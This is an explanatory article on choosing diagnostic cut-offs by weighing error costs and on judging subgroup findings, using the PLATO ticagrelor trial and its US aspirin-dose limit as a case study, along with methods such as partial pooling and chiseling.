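The harm from each type of error varies too. According to *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables*, screening for a dangerous, fast-growing disease calls for high sensitivity, while a diagnosis that leads to risky treatment calls for high specificity. The right cut-off can depend on its purpose even within one group of patients. For people with diabetes, *Validation of the PHQ-9 as a screening instrument for depression* recommends a cut-off of 12 for clinical screening, to limit false alarms, and 10 for research on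 how common depression is.

Youden's index hides this choice. If M is the cost of a missed case and F the cost of a false alarm, the expected cost per patient is

prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × M + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × F.

Choosing the highest J minimises this cost only if M/F equals (1 − prevalence)/prevalence. That ratio treats a missed case as 9 times as bad as a false alarm at a prevalence of 10%, and 49 times as bad at 2%. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, doubts that this ratio reflects what decision-makers want, since it depends only on how common the disease is.

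Suppose a questionnaire has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 73% at a cut-off of 6, 80% and 82% at 8, and 60% and 93% at 12. The cut-off of 8 has the highest J. The table shows the total harm per 1,000 patients, measured in false alarms, with the lowest value in each row in bold.

| Prevalence | Cost of a missed case | Cut-off of 6 | Cut-off of 8 | Cut-off of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 279 | 222 | **183** |
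| 10% | 9 | 351 | **342** | 423 |
| 10% | 20 | **483** | 562 | 863 |
| 30% | 3 | **297** | 306 | 409 |

If a missed case counts as much as 3 false alarms, the best of these cut-offs is 12 in the clinic with 10% prevalence and 6 in the clinic with 30% prevalence, even though the questionnaire is equally accurate in both.

A clinic can adapt its cut-off without searching for the best one in a small local sample. It can first decide how many false positives it would accept to avoid one missed case, then take the sensitivity and specificity of every cut-off from a large pooled study and use local data only to estimate prevalence. With 200 local patients and a prevalence of 10%, the standard error of the prevalence is about 2 percentage points, compared with about 9 for a sensitivity estimated from the 20 patients who have the condition. The clinic still needs to check the chosen cut-off on its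 own patients, because sensitivity and specificity may differ from those in the pooled study.

A clinic that decides how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm can still overfit its cut-offs if it estimates accuracy from a small sample. When Thiele and Hirschfeld weighted a missed case ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the cut-offs that minimized the weighted errors were 2 for women and 3 for men. But those cut-offs came from the same 36 people who had attempted suicide, so the difference is weak evidence for treating men and women differently.

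## An aspirin limit found by subgroup search

In 1988, the ISIS-2 trial showed that aspirin reduces deaths after a heart attack. Its investigators also split the 17,187 patients by star sign, to show how subgroup results can mislead. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% for patients born under Gemini or Libra and to lower them by 28% for everyone else. An interaction test comparing the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.002. But the 12 signs form 66 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for picking the worst pair raises the p-value above 0.1.

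A difference between countries is harder to dismiss than one between star signs, which nobody thinks change how aspirin works. In 2009, the PLATO trial found that the heart drug ticagrelor did better than the older drug clopidogrel worldwide but apparently worse in the United States. The search for a reason led to a limit of 100 mg of aspirin a day on ticagrelor's US label.

### Ticagrelor inside and outside the United States

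PLATO enrolled 18,624 patients in 43 countries who had just had a heart attack or a severe episode of angina. Both drugs stop blood platelets from clumping, and nearly all the patients also took aspirin. The main outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular causes. The hazard ratio compares how quickly this outcome occurred in the two groups, and a value below 1 favours ticagrelor.

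The hazard ratio for the whole trial was 0.84, according to ticagrelor's current label, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Highlights of Prescribing Information*. BioCentury's *FDA questions Brilinta efficacy discrepancies* gives separate ratios for the US and the other countries (Brilinta is ticagrelor's brand name). The US p-value of 0.146, from *The PARTHENON Clinical Development Program*, implies an approximate confidence interval for the US ratio. Removing the US data from the overall result gives an approximate interval for the other countries.

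| Patients | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.84 | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| United States | 1.27 | about 0.92 to 1.75 |
| Other countries | 0.81 | about 0.74 to 0.89 |

The interaction test uses the logarithms of the hazard ratios. These are 0.239 for the US, with a standard error of 0.164, and −0.211 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.047. The difference divided by its standard error is

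(0.239 + 0.211) / √(0.164² + 0.047²) = 2.63,

which gives p = 0.009, the same value as in the label.

That p-value doesn't account for how the investigators chose the comparison. Region was one of 31 variables they had planned to examine, according to the American College of Cardiology's *An Inconvenient Finding* (2012). The planned test compared four large regions and gave p = 0.045. They then traced the difference to the US and made an unplanned comparison between the US and everywhere else.

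If none of the 31 variables changed the drug's effect and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value of 0.045 or less about 76% of the time, and 0.009 or less about 24% of the time. The 24% figure doesn't account for the freedom to redraw the regions. According to a commentary on a *New England Journal of Medicine* blog, the result is no longer significant after correction for 31 comparisons, and the overall estimate is the best guide to the effect in the US.

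Mahaffey and colleagues (2011) calculated in *Ticagrelor Compared With Clopidogrel by Geographic Region* that at least one of the four planned regions would favour clopidogrel by chance 32% of the time. The US hazard ratio of 1.27 is more surprising. If the true ratio were 0.84 everywhere, a country with as much data as the US would show a ratio above 1 about 14% of the time, but a ratio of 1.27 or more only 0.6% of the time. Schou and Marschner (2014) used PLATO in *Methods for Exploring Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Subgroup Analysis* to illustrate a more general way to compare observed regional differences with those expected by chance.

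### The search through 37 factors

The investigators first looked for mistakes. They found no sign that sites had mixed up the drugs, and American patients in the ticagrelor group had the expected blood levels of ticagrelor, as Journal Watch (2010) reported.

Two statistical groups then searched independently for an explanation. Mahaffey and colleagues describe 37 factors, including patients' characteristics and the other treatments they received. To explain the gap, a factor must both differ between the US and other countries and change how well ticagrelor works. The researchers added factors to a regression model and checked how much of the regional difference remained. Only the daily aspirin dose accounted for a substantial part of it.

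In the US, 53.6% of patients took a median aspirin dose of at least 300 mg a day, compared with 1.7% elsewhere. Among American patients, the hazard ratio was 1.62 (95% interval 0.99 to 2.64) at that dose and 0.73 (0.40 to 1.33) at 100 mg or less.

An interaction test on those two American results gives a p-value of about 0.04. If 37 independent factors had no real effect, at least one would produce a p-value that low nearly 80% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers were looking for a factor that explained the gap between countries, not for the smallest p-value within the US.

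Aspirin dose is also hard to separate from nationality. About 70% of the patients on high doses were American, so another feature of American care could produce a similar pattern. Outside the US, fewer than 300 patients took high doses, too few to estimate ticagrelor's effect with any precision.

PLATO also didn't assign aspirin doses at random. Doctors chose them and could change them after a patient had started ticagrelor or clopidogrel. If a patient's condition influenced the dose, a comparison by dose could mix up cause and effect. Mahaffey and colleagues tried to limit this with landmark analyses at eight points in time, which classify patients by what has happened by then and count only later outcomes. These analyses also linked ticagrelor's best results to low aspirin doses. The researchers still concluded that chance alone could explain the regional difference.

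### How the limit reached the label

In 2010, the FDA's outside advisers voted 7 to 1 for approval but urged the agency to require a new trial in American patients. The FDA instead asked the manufacturer, AstraZeneca, for a more detailed analysis of aspirin, and approved the drug in July 2011. The Pink Sheet's *AstraZeneca's Brilinta Approved With Aspirin Warning* (2011) reports that the label carried a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, limiting aspirin to 100 mg a day.

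The exact limit of 100 mg came more from medical practice than from the subgroup results. PLATO's protocol had recommended 75 to 100 mg and allowed more. In the US, 57% of patients took more than 100 mg and 54% took more than 300 mg. Only about 3% took a dose in between, so the US results could not show whether a limit of 100 mg was better than one of 200 mg.

The FDA's main argument for the limit is that higher doses have no established benefit for these patients. The limit therefore does patients little harm if aspirin doesn't interfere with ticagrelor, and it preserves ticagrelor's benefit if aspirin does. Withholding ticagrelor from Americans on the same evidence would have been riskier, because they would have lost a better drug if the US result was due to chance.

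The warning has since become less prominent. The box in the FDA's 2020 label, *Full Prescribing Information*, still included a statement that aspirin doses above 100 mg reduce ticagrelor's effectiveness. In its March 2024 *Supplement Approval* letter, the FDA accepted new wording to replace the advice not to exceed 100 mg, on the grounds that the label already gives the right dose for each use.

In the current label, revised in May 2026, the boxed warning covers only bleeding. The FDA still recommends 75 to 100 mg of aspirin a day and advises against higher doses. For patients who have had a procedure to open a blocked artery, it now also suggests considering ticagrelor without aspirin.

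### Evidence for a real effect of aspirin

The FDA warns that the pattern came from an unplanned analysis, but gives two reasons to take it seriously. Higher aspirin doses were associated with worse results for ticagrelor both inside and outside the US, and the pattern was similar for heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths. This agreement is useful but limited evidence, because all the results come from one trial and few patients outside the US took high doses.

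A biological explanation is possible too. Low doses of aspirin already block most of the platelet signal the drug targets. Higher doses may also reduce prostacyclin, a substance that widens blood vessels and helps keep platelets from clumping. In an experiment on rat artery cells, *High-Dose, but Not Low-Dose, Aspirin Impairs Anticontractile Effect of Ticagrelor* found that high doses weakened one of ticagrelor's effects on blood vessels. But researchers can often find a plausible mechanism for a result they already know, and the rat experiment didn't measure heart attacks.

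The bleeding data are evidence against a simple interaction in platelets. If high-dose aspirin made ticagrelor less effective at preventing clots, we might also expect it to reduce the extra bleeding that ticagrelor causes. But the NEJM commentary reports almost the same relative risk of bleeding in the US (1.09) and elsewhere (1.10). High-dose aspirin could still affect blood vessels without changing bleeding.

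### Doubts about the trial's conduct

A third possibility is that the American results were the more reliable ones. *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial* (Doshi, 2024), an investigation for the medical journal *The BMJ*, reports that FDA medical officer Thomas Marciniak reached that view in 2011 and recommended against approval. FDA leaders overruled him. One senior official reasoned that the agency should approve the drug whether the US result came from chance or from aspirin.

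Critics point out that AstraZeneca checked the data at many sites itself, but outside staff did all the monitoring in the US, Russia, Georgia and Israel, where ticagrelor did worse. A later statistical analysis found no reason to suspect that monitoring had affected the results. However, Doshi found that the analysis didn't directly compare sites monitored by the company with the rest, and that its lead author had been AstraZeneca's chief statistician.

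The monitoring explanation deserves the same caution as the aspirin one. There are a vast number of ways to group 43 countries, and critics proposed this grouping after seeing the results.

Doshi also examined how a central committee classified outcomes. The committee was not supposed to know which drug each patient had taken. Local doctors had reported heart attacks in 504 patients on ticagrelor and 548 on clopidogrel. After the committee's review, the figures were 504 and 593, which raised the apparent reduction in heart attacks from about 8% to 15%.

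The committee also could not agree on the cause of 20 deaths, 17 of them in the clopidogrel group. If such disputes were equally likely in both groups, a split that uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time. But a reporter who checks many features of a trial's records will probably find some imbalance by chance, so that probability overstates the evidence. The main publication also left out 45 deaths that the investigators discovered after the patients had withdrawn consent, and that finding doesn't depend on a statistical test.

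The US Department of Justice investigated the trial and closed the case in 2014 without taking action. It later told *The BMJ* that the allegations lacked sufficient merit. In a follow-up investigation, BMJ Group reported serious misreporting in platelet studies that had supported the drug's approval. This weakens the case for treating the worldwide result as the fixed standard for judging the US result, though it doesn't prove the worldwide result wrong.

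### What later trials could test

Three large trials later compared ticagrelor with a placebo in patients who were also taking aspirin:

| Trial | Patients | Aspirin dose | Hazard ratio for main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 21,162 with a past heart attack | 75–150 mg | 0.84 |
| THEMIS | 19,220 with diabetes and coronary disease | 75–150 mg | 0.90 |
| THALES | 11,016 with a recent minor stroke or warning stroke | 300–325 mg at first, then 75–100 mg | 0.83 |

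These trials support ticagrelor's benefit with low-dose aspirin. No group took high doses of aspirin long term, so the trials could not test whether such doses cancel that benefit. They also didn't test whether ticagrelor is better than clopidogrel.

Trials that did compare the two drugs were smaller. In the PHILO trial in East Asia, the main outcome occurred in 9.0% of patients on ticagrelor and 6.3% on clopidogrel. But PHILO was too small to detect a difference reliably, as *Clopidogrel Versus Prasugrel Versus Ticagrelor in Patients with Acute Coronary Syndrome* notes. Some cardiologists think that better stents and other treatments have lowered patients' risk since PLATO, leaving less for a stronger drug to prevent.

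The Canadian TC4 trial found similar results with the two drugs. However, *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* reports that the trial's main analysis combined its own data with the North American results from PLATO. That analysis was therefore not an independent check on the PLATO results.

The limit also makes the question harder to study. If doctors follow the label, few patients take ticagrelor with high-dose aspirin, so ordinary medical records contain little evidence about the combination.

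### Partial pooling of the US result

Doctors who need an estimate for American patients don't have to choose between 1.27 and 0.84. Partial pooling gives a value in between:

estimate = m + w × (y − m), where w = r² / (r² + s²).

Here y is the logarithm of the US hazard ratio, m is the logarithm of the overall ratio, s is the standard error of y, and r is the standard deviation of the true log hazard ratios across regions. The weight w rises from near 0 toward 1 as the regional data become more precise or the regions differ more.

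For PLATO, y = 0.239, m = −0.174 and s = 0.164. r is uncertain because a handful of regions is too few to estimate well how much true effects vary, so the table shows the result under two assumptions. The intervals also allow for the uncertainty in the overall estimate.

| Assumed r | True hazard ratios in 95% of regions | Weight on US data | Estimate for the US | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
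| 0.05 | 0.76 to 0.93 | 8% | 0.87 | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| 0.20 | 0.57 to 1.24 | 60% | 1.08 | 0.84 to 1.38 |

Ticagrelor probably helps Americans almost as much as other patients if its effect varies little between regions, but if the effect varies a lot, the best estimate for Americans is slight harm, with wide uncertainty. The estimate crosses 1 when r is about 0.14. At that value, ticagrelor would be worse than clopidogrel in about one region in nine. Anyone who interprets the US result as evidence of harm has to find that much variation plausible.

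The calculation treats the US as a typical region. A doctor who had good reason before the trial to expect a different effect in the US should not pull the US estimate so far towards those of the other regions.

### Selecting a subgroup with a guarantee

Partial pooling improves an estimate for a known subgroup. Other methods search for a subgroup in which a treatment works, and limit the probability of returning one in which it doesn't.

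**Sample splitting** is the simplest method. An analyst picks a subgroup on one part of the data and tests it once on the rest, much as a model is tuned on one dataset and evaluated on held-out data. The test is valid under few assumptions beyond independent patients and random assignment to treatment, but it has less data. Half of PLATO's American patients would have had about 75 outcomes, so the US hazard ratio in that half would have needed to be about 1.6 or more to be statistically significant.

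A team may also want to use the second part to choose a cut-off, such as what share of patients to treat when a model ranks them by predicted benefit. *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning* (Imai and Li, 2024) gives a lower bound on the average benefit that holds for every possible share at once, so the team can pick the share with the highest bound. In the paper's simulations, this approach covered the true value 95% to 96% of the time, compared with 70% to 87% for ordinary intervals that ignored the choice.

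They applied it to a trial of oestrogen in 252 men with prostate cancer, using 40% of the data to train each model. Oestrogen had no apparent benefit overall. One model identified 18.8% of patients as likely to gain the most, with an estimated gain of 27.2 months of life and a 90% lower bound of 4.5 months, but that group contained only about 28 of the patients used for evaluation. A second model selected 32.2% of patients, with a lower bound of 2.1 months. A third selected 91.2%, and its results did not rule out harm. Picking the best of the three would need a further correction.

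**Optimal subgroup selection** offers a stronger guarantee. Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2023), in *Optimal Subgroup Selection*, look for the largest group in which the expected result reaches a set threshold for every kind of patient in it, not just on average. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the range of patient characteristics, such as age and blood pressure, into small boxes.
2. Test whether the expected result reaches the threshold throughout each box, and combine the tests with Holm's procedure.
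3. Return the largest region of an allowed shape, such as a rectangle, that fits inside the boxes that passed.

With a 5% error limit, the probability that the region includes any type of patient below the threshold is at most 5%. This guarantee requires a limit on how sharply the expected result can change between similar patients. Without one, a box could contain a small group of patients who do badly and whom the sample missed. Reeve and colleagues prove that if the researcher doesn't know such a limit, no method with this guarantee can do better than one that ignores the data. Under further conditions, researchers can estimate the limit from the data.

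**Chiseling** avoids that assumption by making a promise only about the subgroup's average. Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025), in *Chiseling*, start with everyone and gradually remove patients:

1. Test whether the average benefit in the current group exceeds the threshold, using part of the permitted 5% error. If it does, stop and report the group.
2. Otherwise, remove some types of patient. Choose which ones using only outside knowledge and the results of patients already removed.
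3. Look at the results of the newly removed patients, and return to step 1.

Suppose the analyst first removes patients over 80 and finds that those among them with kidney disease did especially badly. The analyst can then remove younger patients with kidney disease without having looked at their individual results. The remaining patients are still like a fresh random sample of their group, except that earlier tests failed, and the later tests allow for that.

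The search can use any machine-learning method. The guarantee is exact for yes-or-no outcomes with independent cases. For randomised trials, it is approximate and improves with sample size, provided extreme results are not too common. Cheng and colleagues found that the method identified better subgroups than existing methods with similar guarantees, in simulations and in a real survey experiment. It improves on sample splitting by using patients' data to guide the search only after those patients have been excluded from the group.

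In PLATO, the overall benefit of ticagrelor was so clear that chiseling, if it looked for a group with any benefit, could stop at the first test and return everyone, including Americans. A method that required evidence of benefit for each type of patient would probably leave Americans out, since their results alone don't show one. To find out whether ticagrelor harms Americans, an analyst would have to search for harm instead of benefit.

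### Judging whether a subgroup effect is credible

Most published subgroup findings lack such guarantees, so readers have to judge them by how they arose. Reeve and colleagues quote a 2005 article by the neurologist Peter Rothwell, who wanted researchers to plan subgroup analyses in advance, justify them and limit them to a few important questions. ICEMAN, a 2020 checklist, contains similar questions about randomised trials. The first five rows of the table follow its main questions, and the last two cover further problems in PLATO.

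| Question | US compared with other countries | Aspirin dose |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers predict the effect and its direction? | They planned to compare regions, but predicted no harm in the US | No |
| Did earlier evidence support it? | No | No earlier trial had tested it |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | p = 0.009, or 0.045 for the planned regions | p of about 0.04 within the US |
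| Did they test few factors or correct for the number? | 31 variables, and not significant after correction | 37 factors |
| Did they avoid an arbitrary cut-off? | Not applicable | 100 mg matched the protocol, but few Americans took 100 to 300 mg |
| Did the feature exist before treatment began? | Yes | Not necessarily, since doctors could change the dose |
| Did separate data confirm it? | No clear confirmation | No |

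A direct test of the aspirin explanation would randomly assign each patient a drug and an aspirin dose. If the effect of dose is as large as it appeared among Americans in PLATO, a trial with about 1,800 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting it. But the true effect is probably smaller, because of the winner's curse. If it is half as large on the logarithmic scale, the trial would need about 7,300 patients for the same chance.
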